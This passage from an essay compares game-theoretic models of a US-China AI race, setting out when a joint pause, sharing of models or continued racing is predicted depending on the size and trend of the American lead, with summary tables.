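| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |
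| 0.4 | Never | Never | C below 4.1 | C above 4.1 |

The top row partly supports Goldstein and Salib. When two states are tied, a joint pause can hold once C reaches 1.6, a lower threshold than at any larger gap. But they may also keep racing until C reaches 8.9, because each is afraid to pause alone. Equal rivals therefore have the most to gain from a treaty they can check and are the least likely to stop without one.

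In the model, a leader that is far ahead pauses even if the laggard does not, because it will probably win anyway and racing would only add the 15 per cent risk. But the model has only one round, so the laggard cannot use the pause to catch up. In Gan's example, the leader could pause alone for only 12 months before losing its lead.

In this model, the decision to pause depends on how dangerous governments believe AI to be. Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived danger is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. But Trump has called the fear that AI threatens humanity a "hoax", according to KSL. If a president sees no danger, the model gives him no reason to pause, whatever the size of the gap.

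*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, is more pessimistic. In its simplest game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The outlook worsens when Root adds decisive new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a first strike. The result for repeated play is surprising, because the prospect of future dealings usually makes cooperation easier. The outlook improves only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control. These could lead the two states to cooperate on keeping the technology from spreading, which is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to a joint laboratory.

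### Size of the lead and its trend

Few of these models include sharing. In Stafford and Trager's, the leader trades its older discoveries for the laggard's restraint. Goldstein and Salib argue for sharing without a formal model, and Plan A is a scenario rather than a formal model. The models by Gan, by Fudenberg and Koh, and by Roussel and colleagues include only restraint, although the matched safety research in Gan's comes close to sharing. A result in favour of a joint pause is therefore not evidence that the leader should hand over its AI models.

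The case for Trump's refusal is strongest if the American lead is large, widening by itself and not very dangerous. Epoch AI found that Chinese public models lag American ones by about seven months on average, which is too short to meet the first condition. If AI is now speeding up its own development, the capability gap may still be widening, and the United States would give up more each year by sharing models or algorithms. That supports refusing to "integrate", but not refusing to agree on safety rules or inspections, which would require the leader to give up much less.

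The table sorts the arguments by the size of the lead and by how the lead would change over time if the leader shared nothing. It leaves out Root, whose results depend on accumulated risk rather than the size of the lead.

| Lead | Shrinking | Steady | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a tie | Goldstein and Salib: call a truce and build a joint laboratory | Roussel and colleagues: a joint pause can hold if disaster is costly enough, but so can a race. Fudenberg and Koh: go slowly together if the risk is high. Stafford and Trager: no deal, because the laggard prefers to race | Gan: a joint pause only if a cheat would need about seven months or more to build a decisive lead |
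| About six months | China Books Review: offer limited access and agree on rules before the lead disappears | Stafford and Trager: share older discoveries in return for restraint, if the gap is neither too small nor too large | Gan: a joint pause of about 19 months, or 25 with matched safety research |
| Large | Break-even rule: share or sell early if the lead will disappear anyway | Stafford and Trager: stop sharing, unless small advances are worth little. Roussel and colleagues: the leader pauses, even alone | Goldstein and Salib: keep racing. Break-even rule: share safety methods at most |
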